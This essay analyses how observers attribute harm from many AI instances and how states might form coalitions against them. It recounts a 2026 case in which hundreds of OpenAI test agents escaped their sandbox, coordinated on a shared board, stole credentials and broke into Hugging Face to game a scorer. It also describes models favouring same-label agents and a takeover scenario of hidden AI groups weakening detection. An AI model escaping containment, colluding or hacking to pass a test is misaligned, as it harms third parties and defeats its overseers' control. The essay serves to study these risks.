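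United systems could look separate if they hid these signs. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that mostly behave well while they wait for a good opportunity, as a population may do before a revolution. A few might misbehave and get caught, and people would treat these cases as isolated incidents. Human allies could rent servers for the rest, so the operation looked like a group of people trading in financial markets. Even if authorities found such a base, he writes, "the full scale and nature of the threat could easily remain ambiguous".

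Systems might also coordinate without exchanging messages. Two copies could cooperate because each expects the other to reason in the same way. Investigators who searched their records for a conspiracy would find only that each instance had made its decision alone.

Favouritism can be invisible in a single record. When Claude gave resources to an agent with a Claude label, it described this as "maximizing efficiency" in 76 per cent of sessions. When the other agent had a different label and Claude kept the resources, it usually said it was focusing on its own task. Either explanation sounds reasonable by itself. Cassel and colleagues found the bias only because they could compare many sessions that were identical except for the label.

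Separate systems can look united because they respond to the same events. Suppose two unconnected trading agents each sell on 90 per cent of days with bad news and 10 per cent of other days. If half of all days bring bad news, each agent sells on half of all days. Someone who did not know about the news would expect two unconnected agents to sell together on 25 per cent of days, but they would do so on 41 per cent. On the days with bad news, they would sell together 81 per cent of the time, as two independent decisions would produce (0.9 × 0.9). To rule out coordination, an observer has to know what else both agents were responding to, and shared training adds influences that are much harder to identify than the news.

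Names can mislead observers as well as the agents. In the games with shuffled labels, someone who saw only the labels and the votes would have found what looked like a bloc of one company's models. Its members did tend to vote together, but they were not instances of the same model. An investigator who attributed the bloc to a flaw in that company's training would have been wrong.

The more reliable test is to change what one system does or sees, keep everything else the same, and see whether the others respond. A developer can do this with its own instances, but an outsider usually can't without the developer's help. If the systems belong to several companies, every company would have to agree.

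## Who was named as the actor in the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see what the intruder was doing on its servers but not where it came from. OpenAI had records of the agents responsible but did not know they had attacked another company. The two companies identified the actor only after comparing their evidence.

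### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

The agents were instances of two OpenAI models taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model had powered the system, but thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an unrestricted model with published weights. Both possibilities would have required someone to send the agents, which no one had done.

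OpenAI discovered its own part in the breach almost by accident. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this first contact to 16 July. On 19 July, an alert notified OpenAI of odd activity by its own agents, but nothing yet linked that activity to Hugging Face. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

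| What the public learned | Date | Days after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system had carried out the attack | 16 July | 5 |
| The models were OpenAI's | 21 July | 10 |
| The agents had used a shared message board | 5 August | 25 |
| About 700 agents had taken part | 26 August | 46 |

For more than a month, people knew whose models had attacked Hugging Face but not how many agents were involved. Even a specialist guessed far too low. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls that when she began investigating the attack for METR, she thought a few agents might have escaped separately, or one agent might have started several sub-agents.

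OpenAI had come close to noticing the group much earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and an internal team saw some of this around 26 May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert found agents in a cyber test using the store as a message board and as a route into the network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the store broke down on 4 July, investigators discovered that agents had taken administrative control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how significant the agents' communication was.

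Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. Staff do seem to have handled each episode as a separate fault, though warnings are easier to recognize afterwards.

The identification also depended on a developer that kept records and was willing to admit its involvement. If somebody had run the agents on a model with published weights, as Hugging Face thought possible, no developer would have had matching records.

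### How united the agents were

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents’ actions and written reasoning.

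Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58 per cent) took part in the attack. That share may understate how united the agents were, because they came and went over several days and some probably never had a chance to join. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5 per cent of them.

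The 90 per cent figure is the best guide to how far the agents actually acted as one, because it covers only those that had both a means of communicating and an opportunity to act. Participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours of one agent showing that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. A rise this sudden is more likely if the agents were responding to one another than if hundreds of them had the same idea independently.

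Most of the agents that found the board had been given, by mistake, a task that was impossible to complete as intended. Instances with the same weights and a workable task had less reason to look for another way to finish. Shared weights were therefore not enough to bring the agents together, which fits Del Giudice and colleagues' finding that copies of a model did not form a bloc without labels. But once agents had a common problem and a way to communicate, nearly all of them joined in. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that used the board, so nobody knows how many of the others would have joined if they had found it.

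Training may also have made these agents unusually ready to cooperate. About 95 per cent of them were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on test versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI offers to the public, with reduced safeguards. Instances of the two models cooperated, but both models came from OpenAI, so the attack is not evidence that models from competing developers would cooperate in the same way.

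The agents divided up their work, but not smoothly. One agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Other agents did most of the coordinating once the attack began. Agents invented rules for claiming a job, putting it on hold or vetoing it, but sometimes ignored them. One announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. After another agent accidentally posted under the wrong name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

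Several agents gave up their chance of passing their own test so that others could learn from the result, occasionally under pressure. One agent proposed such an experiment but withdrew because its own task might fail. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, and another that continued but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. These cases suggest that individual agents made separate decisions, although the group mostly acted together.

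Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an external process had ended their runs. Those that stopped included all eleven that the investigators had classified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. A group that can lose all its main coordinators when a batch of computing jobs ends is much more fragile than a state.

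On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of OpenAI's software store. An observer could count this as one campaign that continued on a different model, or as the work of a second group that happened to find what the first had left.

### What the agents were trying to do

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and said they had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents had searched Hugging Face mainly for information that would help them fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any of the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

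The investigators had AI agents classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons. The main one was information about the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check the individual classifications.

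Perceived intentions are one of Walt's four factors, and the agents' actions looked more hostile than their reasons were. Someone who saw only stolen credentials and copied files could reasonably infer that an enemy of Hugging Face was responsible. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents would presumably have targeted any company that seemed to hold the information they wanted.

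The absence of hostility is only partly reassuring. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. They would also have been hard to deter by threatening the usual consequences of a crime, because they were concerned with a test score. OpenAI might have removed much of the motive by telling them how the scoring worked, but it did not know they had misunderstood it.

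The evidence about the agents' aims and unity is also less reliable because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They did not find it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. They also warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and may have made them seem better coordinated than they were. If so, an AI analyst could make the same error that Jervis attributed to governments.

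### An agent, a company or a swarm

Most early accounts described a single attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) referred to one agent in its headline but to "the attacker's agents" in its text. On 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward, ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) described a single agent to Thai organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for heads of corporate security, attributed the attack to "an OpenAI model" and added that "No human directed the attack."

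Accounts of the incident often referred to a single agent even after OpenAI had said that several models were involved. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) describes "the agent" moving from one system to the next. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* mentions "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models", as if the models were parts of a single agent.

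Hugging Face had some reason to see one attacker, because it was investigating a single series of intrusions in which the same stolen credentials and tools recurred. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report on a talk by Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, the security team first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. Their number and style suggested that this was not an ordinary human attack. But hundreds of attempts by one program could look much the same to the target as a few attempts by each of hundreds of agents.

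Once the message board became known, writers could use "swarm" to describe many agents and one actor at the same time. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* first refers to several agents forming a "swarm", then to "its goal" in the singular. The agents used similar words in their own reasoning, including "peers" and "collective". Cotra also uses "swarm" and "collective", so a reader may find it hard to tell how much the impression of a single actor came from the evidence and how much from the agents' own vocabulary.

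Other accounts did not focus on the agents at all. In August, Axios made OpenAI the subject of its headline and listed what the company had missed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the same events a "rogue AI incident", which could suggest a danger from AI in general. Axios's readers would probably look to OpenAI for an explanation, while Fortune's might worry about its competitors' products.

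In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, at least one reader singled out an individual agent, asking for the name of the one that had refused to join so that people could honour it. This contrasts with the group-mind experiments, in which people saw less mind in the members of a close-knit group. A record of the agent's reasons may have been enough to make it stand out.

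Whether one counts by model or by model family also affects which products appear to have been involved. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports OpenAI's statement that its forthcoming model Astra had no part in the incident. OpenAI's technical report is consistent with that statement, but it also says that the model whose agents regained control of the software store on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra. Those agents were acting against OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's. Someone who counts by family would still want to know what the two models had in common, even though a count by model would clear Astra completely.

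### Other cases from the same year

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the episodes involved three Claude models and went back to April. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that an agent running Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The agent then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.

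| Case | Who acted | Who was named | Time taken | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software store, 26 June to 5 July | Agents in a cyber test | The test, inside OpenAI | 1 day to trace it to the test, 9 to discover the full takeover | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | About 700 agents on two models | An unknown AI system, then OpenAI | 9 days to trace it to OpenAI | OpenAI |
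| Three organisations, from April | Agents on three Claude models | Anthropic and its models | Up to 4 months until disclosure | Anthropic |

In all three cases, the company running the agents supplied evidence that identified them. A case would not appear in such a table if the operator failed to notice its agents' attack or kept quiet about it. The times listed may therefore make identification look quicker and more reliable than it is.

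The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs and counted them by model. Counting this way helps identify which models need more work. It is less useful for determining whether instances acted together, because 19 unrelated lapses and a joint plan with 19 steps would produce the same total.

Companies tended to define their own cases narrowly. Dubach notes that OpenAI described incidents involving the Institute and the testing firm Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. That may well be correct about which agents took part. But Wijk and colleagues point out that agents from other companies had improvised message boards too, so separate incidents could still have a similar cause.

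Journalists and security specialists were more inclined to group the cases. SC Media's article, based on a review by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, discusses OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents alongside malware that spread through software packages. The review links the cases by weak permissions and poor isolation, without claiming that the two companies' agents worked together. This grouping resembles the generalising from one chatbot to others that Manoli and colleagues found, but it also had a practical reason, since the same precautions would help against several of the attacks.

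### Where the responses were aimed

OpenAI directed its response at models. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models, and two days later it stopped training and running the main model involved and others derived from it. It did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, whose test versions had lacked the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI thus treated the main model's weights as the source of danger, but attributed the danger from GPT-5.6 Sol to the conditions under which it ran.

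Politicians and regulators questioned companies. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating several developers. According to Axios, the FTC began its investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack cannot have been the original reason for it. A company can produce documents and pay a fine, so it is a practical target even for an official who regards the agents as the real danger.

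The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* were both aimed at the whole field. The essay called for the industry to coordinate the speed of its progress. To support slowing every developer, people need only think that the developers' methods have similar flaws, or that competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone.

Investigators had less freedom to choose what they examined. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read began on or after 7 July. Their seven agreed questions covered collaboration between instances, but not whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The May message boards and the events of 19 July fell outside that period. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though the investigators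 say that, apart from the cuts marked in the report, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion wanted a neutral body with access like that of American transport accident investigators. METR had also proposed broader investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR thinks they should address, including whether instances colluded and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. An investigation with that scope could have examined whether the May and July groups were connected through training, even though OpenAI had erased the earlier messages.

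### Attribution without a struggle for power

Cotra thinks the attack came alarmingly close to something much worse. Compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, she considers it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects agents will soon be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She adds that these agents made little effort to hide from people, and that future ones might hide much better if they tried.

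A reader who replied to Cotra doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, because the agents might just have been trying very hard to finish their task. The evidence partly supports this objection, since the agents were trying to pass a test and there is no sign that they sought lasting control over people or territory. But while cheating on the test, they acquired credentials, computing resources and allies, which would also be useful in a bid for power. Outsiders might not be able to tell such cheating from a bid for power until the agents' aims became clear.

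None of the incidents forced governments to choose between joining the AI systems and opposing them. The agents had nothing to offer an ally and no territory to defend, and their operators could shut them down. The incidents are therefore evidence about attribution, and only indirectly about balancing. Hugging Face's reaction illustrates how much attribution can matter. The company reported the crime to the police before it knew who the attacker was. After learning that the agents had come from an OpenAI test, it worked with OpenAI on the investigation and joined OpenAI's programme for trusted users of its cyber tools.

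## How a coalition forms, or fails to, when observers name different adversaries

Hugging Face could settle who had attacked it by comparing records with one other company. But states that wanted to act together against a dangerous AI would have to notice harm, link separate events, name a source, learn that other states had named the same one, agree who pays, and then act. Even if each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, an illustrative figure, all six would succeed only 53 per cent of the time.

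### From harm to joint action

Harm from many AI instances could reach its victims in small amounts, which would make it easier to miss than an invasion. One firm loses a password, another finds a damaged file, and both assume an ordinary criminal was responsible. Some victims will keep quiet to protect their reputations, so a government might never hear of most cases.

Linking such events usually takes somebody who knows what to look for. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes how, on 13 May, two months before the main attack, OpenAI's agents used two Hugging Face accounts they had taken over to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to test its network. OpenAI disclosed part of this in August, but an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found the rest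 only in September. A specialist at the security company SentinelOne agreed that the activity closely matched the agents' known behaviour, but none of that behaviour was known in May.

Observers who agree on what happened can still attribute it to different sources. After OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack, The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quoted two academics who disagreed about whom to blame. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to blaming the technology, because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thought the AI had carried out the attack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both descriptions fit the facts, but a government that followed Cools would question OpenAI's managers, while one that followed Shea-Blymyer would worry about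 any system with similar capabilities, whoever owned it.

Governments also have to find out whether they agree, because they can use the same words to mean different adversaries. Two ministers might both condemn "OpenAI's models" when one wants the weights deleted and the other wants the company fined. Britain and France did not have this problem in 1939, because both meant the same state when they spoke of Germany.

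States that agree on the source of a threat may still disagree about who should bear the losses from acting against it. A state that hosts the data centres would lose tax revenue by closing them, and a state whose hospitals rely on the model would lose a service. A state with neither would lose little and might demand the strongest action. A single refusal can then defeat joint action, because the model can be moved. If nine countries shut down every instance and a tenth refuses, somebody can copy the weights to the tenth country and run the model there, provided that the country has enough chips.

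A coalition may also have limited time. Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* argues that a rising state's opponents cannot combine at first, because coordinating would burden them more than the threat does. As the state grows, some of its allies desert it and neutral states turn against it. If it keeps growing, it may reach what he calls the absolute security threshold, beyond which no coalition could defeat it and the other states side with it. A dispute over which AI systems make up the adversary makes coordinating harder, so opposition starts later, but the dispute does not postpone the threshold. Fiammenghi's curve relates a state's security to its power, not to time, so it can't be used to estimate how long a coalition against AI would have.

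### Ten states, one adversary

In a hypothetical example, ten states each decide independently which party endangers them, and a coalition forms if at least six name the same AI model family. If each state names that family with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* states name it is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* states from ten. The chance of a coalition is the sum of these values for *k* from six to ten, which is about 97 per cent if *p* is 0.8 and about 17 per cent if *p* is 0.4.

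The states in the second case need not be complacent. Suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of naming the model family, a 35 per cent chance of naming the developer and a 25 per cent chance of naming the country where the developer has its offices. Every state then sees a threat, but 72 per cent of the time no six agree on what it is. Another 11 per cent of the time, a coalition forms against the developer or the country.

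Real states influence one another. The table compares independent judgement with two simple kinds of copying.

| How the states decide | Coalition forms if *p* is 0.8 | Coalition forms if *p* is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges for itself | 97% | 17% |
| Two blocs of five each follow a leader | 64% | 16% |
| All ten follow one state | 80% | 40% |

Following a single leader helps if most states would have missed the adversary on their own, and does harm if most would have recognised it. Two blocs do worse than independent states in both cases because either leader can prevent a coalition by naming a different adversary. For example, if one bloc followed Washington and the other Beijing, the views of the remaining eight governments would not affect whether a coalition formed.

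A convincing public warning could do more than copying to help a coalition form. If it raised *p* from 0.4 to 0.8 and states still judged for themselves, the chance of a coalition would rise from 17 to 97 per cent. Each government would also know that the others had heard the warning, which it could not assume about a secret intelligence report. But a warning can just as easily lead states to name the wrong adversary. If ten governments sign a joint accusation based on one agency's report, the accusation reflects only one independent judgement.

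The rule for joint decisions matters as much as the quality of the evidence. In a talk summarised by CNA (2022), an American security research organisation, the political scientist Timothy Crawford called NATO's unanimity rule a weakness because a competitor needs to win over only one member, however minor. If all ten states in the example had to agree, a coalition would form only 11 per cent of the time with *p* at 0.8, and almost never with *p* at 0.4.

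Counting states exaggerates the importance of small ones. Fiammenghi points out that many states sided with Napoleon and that Austria fought him almost alone in 1809, yet French security still suffered because it depended on what the strongest powers did. A few countries host most of the chips that run advanced AI, and they could probably achieve more than all the others together. Agreement among them would matter more than agreement among a majority of states, but it might be harder to get because some of them are rivals.

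### Leaving the cost to others

States that have named the same adversary may each wait for another to oppose it. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, tried to explain why European powers did this before 1939 but "chain-ganged" before 1914, tying themselves so closely to their allies that one reckless member could drag the others into war. Waltz's theory allowed for both mistakes but did not predict which to expect. Christensen and Snyder argue that it depends on whether governments believe attack or defence has the advantage.

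Leaders who expect attackers to win quickly can't risk letting an ally fall. In 1912, the French leader Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. If leaders expect attackers to get bogged down, they can stand aside and let others exhaust the aggressor. Leaders in the 1930s expected this because of the trench warfare of 1914–18. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that Britain had an opportunity to take the lead. Both expectations were almost exactly wrong, since defence had the advantage in 1914 and attack was much stronger by the late 1930s.

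The explanation rests mainly on two wars, and other differences between them may have mattered. Christensen and Snyder address the most obvious alternative, that ideology prevented France and the Soviet Union from cooperating, by pointing out that republican France had formed a tight alliance with autocratic Russia before 1914.

AI that ran as many instances would probably make governments confident that they could defend themselves. Each incident would look small, and the operator would often have stopped it before other governments heard of it, so leaving the matter to the country concerned would seem sensible. If the instances were parts of one adversary, governments would be repeating the mistake of the 1930s, when they let Hitler take isolated targets one at a time. A demonstration that AI could disable a country in an afternoon might instead lead governments to back an ally's accusation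 before checking it. If the ally had identified the wrong adversary, the whole alliance would then share its error.

Confidence in other states can also weaken a coalition. Suppose that stopping the adversary is worth 100 units to each of the ten states, and that a state gives up 10 units by joining the coalition. One state's decision changes the outcome only if exactly five of the other nine join. If each of the nine joins with probability 0.8, this happens 6.6 per cent of the time, so joining gains a state 6.6 units on average, less than the 10 it gives up. If each joins with probability 0.4, it happens 16.7 per cent of the time, and the average gain of 16.7 units makes joining worthwhile. A state that thinks only of its own gains would therefore stay out when the coalition looked almost certain to succeed, and if every state reasoned this way, the coalition would fail.

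Waltz expected buck-passing to disappear in a world of two opposing superpowers, because no smaller ally could confront a superpower alone. If only the United States and China could stop a powerful AI, each might still hope that the other would take on the burden, especially if the AI had first caused damage on the other's territory.

### Divided governments

A single government can also fail to respond to a threat because its members disagree. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, calls this underbalancing and thinks that fragmented states are the most prone to it. In his later book of the same name, he traces it to four domestic conditions: elite agreement, elite cohesion, social cohesion, and the government's vulnerability. He tested the theory on Britain and France between the world wars, among other cases.

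Schweller's definition includes states that fail to recognise a threat, but he considers other failures more common. Resnick's 2007 review, also titled *Unanswered Threats*, quotes him as writing that threatened countries "more typically" have not reacted, and "more typically still" have responded in paltry and imprudent ways. Schweller was writing about states facing other states, but his judgement suggests that even perfect agreement about an AI adversary would leave the most common failures in place.

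Disagreement about the adversary could also cause those later failures. Imagine a cabinet in which the economy minister blames the company, the science minister blames the model and the defence minister blames a foreign government. They might compromise on a small fine, a voluntary test and a slightly tighter export rule. None of these measures would be strong enough to work, even if the minister who proposed it had identified the right adversary.

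### Blaming a rival state

Governments already have enemies, and an attack by AI instances from a rival's territory would seem to confirm their suspicions of that rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure countries that fear its AI. They warn that US adversaries might believe that American companies and their government were closely linked even if they were not. They cite Xiao's research on Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, a program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the program as evidence of American state power, although its developer, DeepMind, was a London company with an American owner.

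The suspicion has some basis. Patell and Guest note that the US government has awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that it might become more involved with such companies. A government that ordered an attack could also claim that its agents had gone rogue. But the belief Jervis described in Hypothesis 9, that other governments control more than they do, would make a false accusation more likely.

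One of Patell and Guest's models suggests how dangerous such an accusation could be. In it, a state fears that a rival that now seems restrained will later turn aggressive and use powerful AI against it. If the state would lose *c* by going to war now and *V* to an aggressive rival, it refrains from war only if the chance of aggression is no higher than *c*/*V*. If those losses are 20 and 100 units, the limit is 20 per cent. Suppose the state puts the chance at 10 per cent, then wrongly concludes that its rival ordered a series of AI attacks and raises its estimate to 30 per cent. In the model, it now prefers war. Its rival might be another victim of the same AI systems, and the two governments best able to stop those systems would be fighting each other.

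### Depending on the adversary

A government that relies on an AI model has more to lose by opposing it. In the buck-passing example, a state that expected little of the others would join the coalition because joining was worth 16.7 units and cost 10. If shutting down the model also cost its economy 10 units, the total cost would be 20 and the state would stay out.

Fiammenghi suggests that a dominant state may avoid opposition by giving its potential opponents benefits. AI instances could avoid opposition in the same way without trying to win goodwill, just by doing the work that customers pay for. The benefit would also be easier to see than the danger. An official who shut down a hospital's scheduling system would hear complaints that day, but might never be able to prove that the shutdown had prevented any harm.

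Dependence could also affect which adversary a government names. A ministry that uses a model every day has a motive to treat each deployment as a separate actor, because it can then regard its own instances as harmless and the dangerous ones as somebody else's. It might well be right, but a neighbour without the model would have no such motive and could see the ministry's caution as a sign that it had already taken the AI's side.

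### Could the United States and China unite?

*The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more hopeful that states can cooperate. MIRI wants an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. It compares this agreement to military coalitions between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, allied with the Soviet Union against Hitler. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a decade-long civil war to resist Japan. MIRI argues that the United States and China "ought to find common cause" against an AI that could destroy them both.

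These examples are good evidence that hostile parties can cooperate. They are weaker evidence about cooperation against an adversary whose identity is in dispute, because every adversary on MIRI's list was an identifiable state, alliance or organisation. The list also includes only coalitions that formed, so it can't show how often states failed to form one.

The Chinese case suggests that rivals may not unite even when they agree on who the invader is. Japanese troops occupied Manchuria in 1931, but the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, wanted to defeat the Communists first. He changed course only after two of his own generals detained him at Xi'an in December 1936. In January 1941, with Japan still occupying much of the country, Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army. If the Chinese parties took five years to unite against an invader they both recognized, Washington and Beijing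 might need longer to unite against an adversary they described differently.

The coalition against the Islamic State (ISIS) is a closer parallel. ISIS had scattered followers, and its opponents distrusted one another. The United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq, and Turkey regarded some of the Kurdish forces fighting ISIS as terrorists. They could all oppose the same enemy without a common plan. But ISIS governed territory under its own name and claimed many of its attacks, while hostile AI systems might do neither.

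MIRI concedes that people could object that the AI threat is not clear, external or beatable. It expects the threat to become clearer and hopes this will happen in time. It adds that one can imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign entity. Like Amodei's version, this assumes that somebody has already grouped the instances together.

The proposal handles the problem of naming an adversary better because it would ban an activity, so its members would not have to agree which system was hostile. In the ten-state example, states that blamed the model family, the developer or the rival country could all support a ban that restricted all three. But each state would also have to accept the ban for itself, and one that blamed its rival would prefer to restrict only the rival. The agreement is also meant to prevent superintelligence from being built, so its success would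 show that states can act on a forecast. It would provide little evidence about whether they could recognise a set of systems that was already gaining power.

### Treating all AI as one enemy

A coalition can also fail because its members define the adversary too broadly. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford, 2011) examines wedge strategies, which states use to try to prevent or break up hostile alliances. Crawford argues that the most effective ones use concessions and other inducements to detach a potential member. A defending state can do this to lesser threats to concentrate on the main one. An expansionist state can do it to the coalition against it, as Germany did when it came to terms with the Soviet Union in 1939. Crawford's *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* (2008) applies the idea to Spain, which stayed out of the war although it could have tried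 to take Gibraltar with German help.

A government can use a wedge strategy only if it distinguishes among its possible opponents. If it treats all AI as one side, it cannot split any of them from the rest, and it may give up systems that would have helped it. Hugging Face used an openly available language model to help fend off the July attack, and a general shutdown of AI would have removed that defence along with the attackers.

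Broad pressure can also unite parties that were separate. CNA studied six attempts by China and Russia to pull allies away from the United States and found only one clear success, in which Russia used arms sales to divide Turkey from its NATO allies. Some of the threats backfired, and Chinese pressure on Australia drove it closer to the United States. If governments threatened every AI developer with closure, competing companies might likewise start sharing lawyers, computing power and security staff. The AI systems might be easier to unite than the companies, since the agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' study formed blocs around any label they saw.

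Pressure does not always have this effect. Izumikawa argues that history contradicts Crawford's claim that coercion strengthens ties between enemies, and that states use coercion when they perceive a grave threat. Taffer, one of the CNA analysts, noted that the United States divided China from the Soviet Union by applying pressure first and offering inducements later. A government could try something similar with AI companies by setting strict rules for all of them, then relaxing the rules for those that open their records to inspectors.

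Offering inducements to the AI systems themselves would be harder. Crawford advises a state to ask whether it can outbid its adversary in offering what the target wants most, but perhaps nobody knows what a given set of instances wants, or whether it wants anything as a group. An AI system, or a company that controlled one, would find it easier to divide the states, since it could offer free access to any government that left the coalition.

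Crawford also tells states to ask about their allies, "Is your main enemy their main enemy?" Allies that disagreed about the main enemy in AI could undo each other's work. One might offer a developer lenient treatment in return for help against a rival country's models, while another tries to shut that developer down.

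## Responding when no single actor can be identified

Allies that disagree about the main enemy can still act together if their response does not depend on naming one. Deterrence and bargaining do depend on it, because someone has to receive the threat or keep the promise. Defence often works without a named enemy. A hospital that repairs a flaw in its software is safer from any intruder who might exploit it, whether one AI agent, 700 of them or a foreign intelligence service. Prevention is an intermediate case, because a ban like the one MIRI proposes needs no named enemy, but governments still need someone to give orders to.

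Governments that cannot identify a single adversary have at least four options. They can hold a state responsible for the AI on its territory, hold the developer responsible, make AI systems traceable, or agree in advance on events that will trigger a joint response.

### Holding the state responsible

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the state behind an AI project as the actor. If a country racing to build superintelligence loses control of the system, every state is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in both cases, and they threaten to sabotage it by means ranging from covert interference with training to strikes on data centres. The racing country expects this and holds back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine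 of mutual assured destruction.

MAIM has an advantage when observers disagree about what to count as the actor, because a government that fears the AI and one that fears the country building it can threaten the same data centres. The proposal also gives states reasons to make large projects visible, and it recommends that they be more open about data centres, build them far from cities, and warn clearly how a conflict would escalate.

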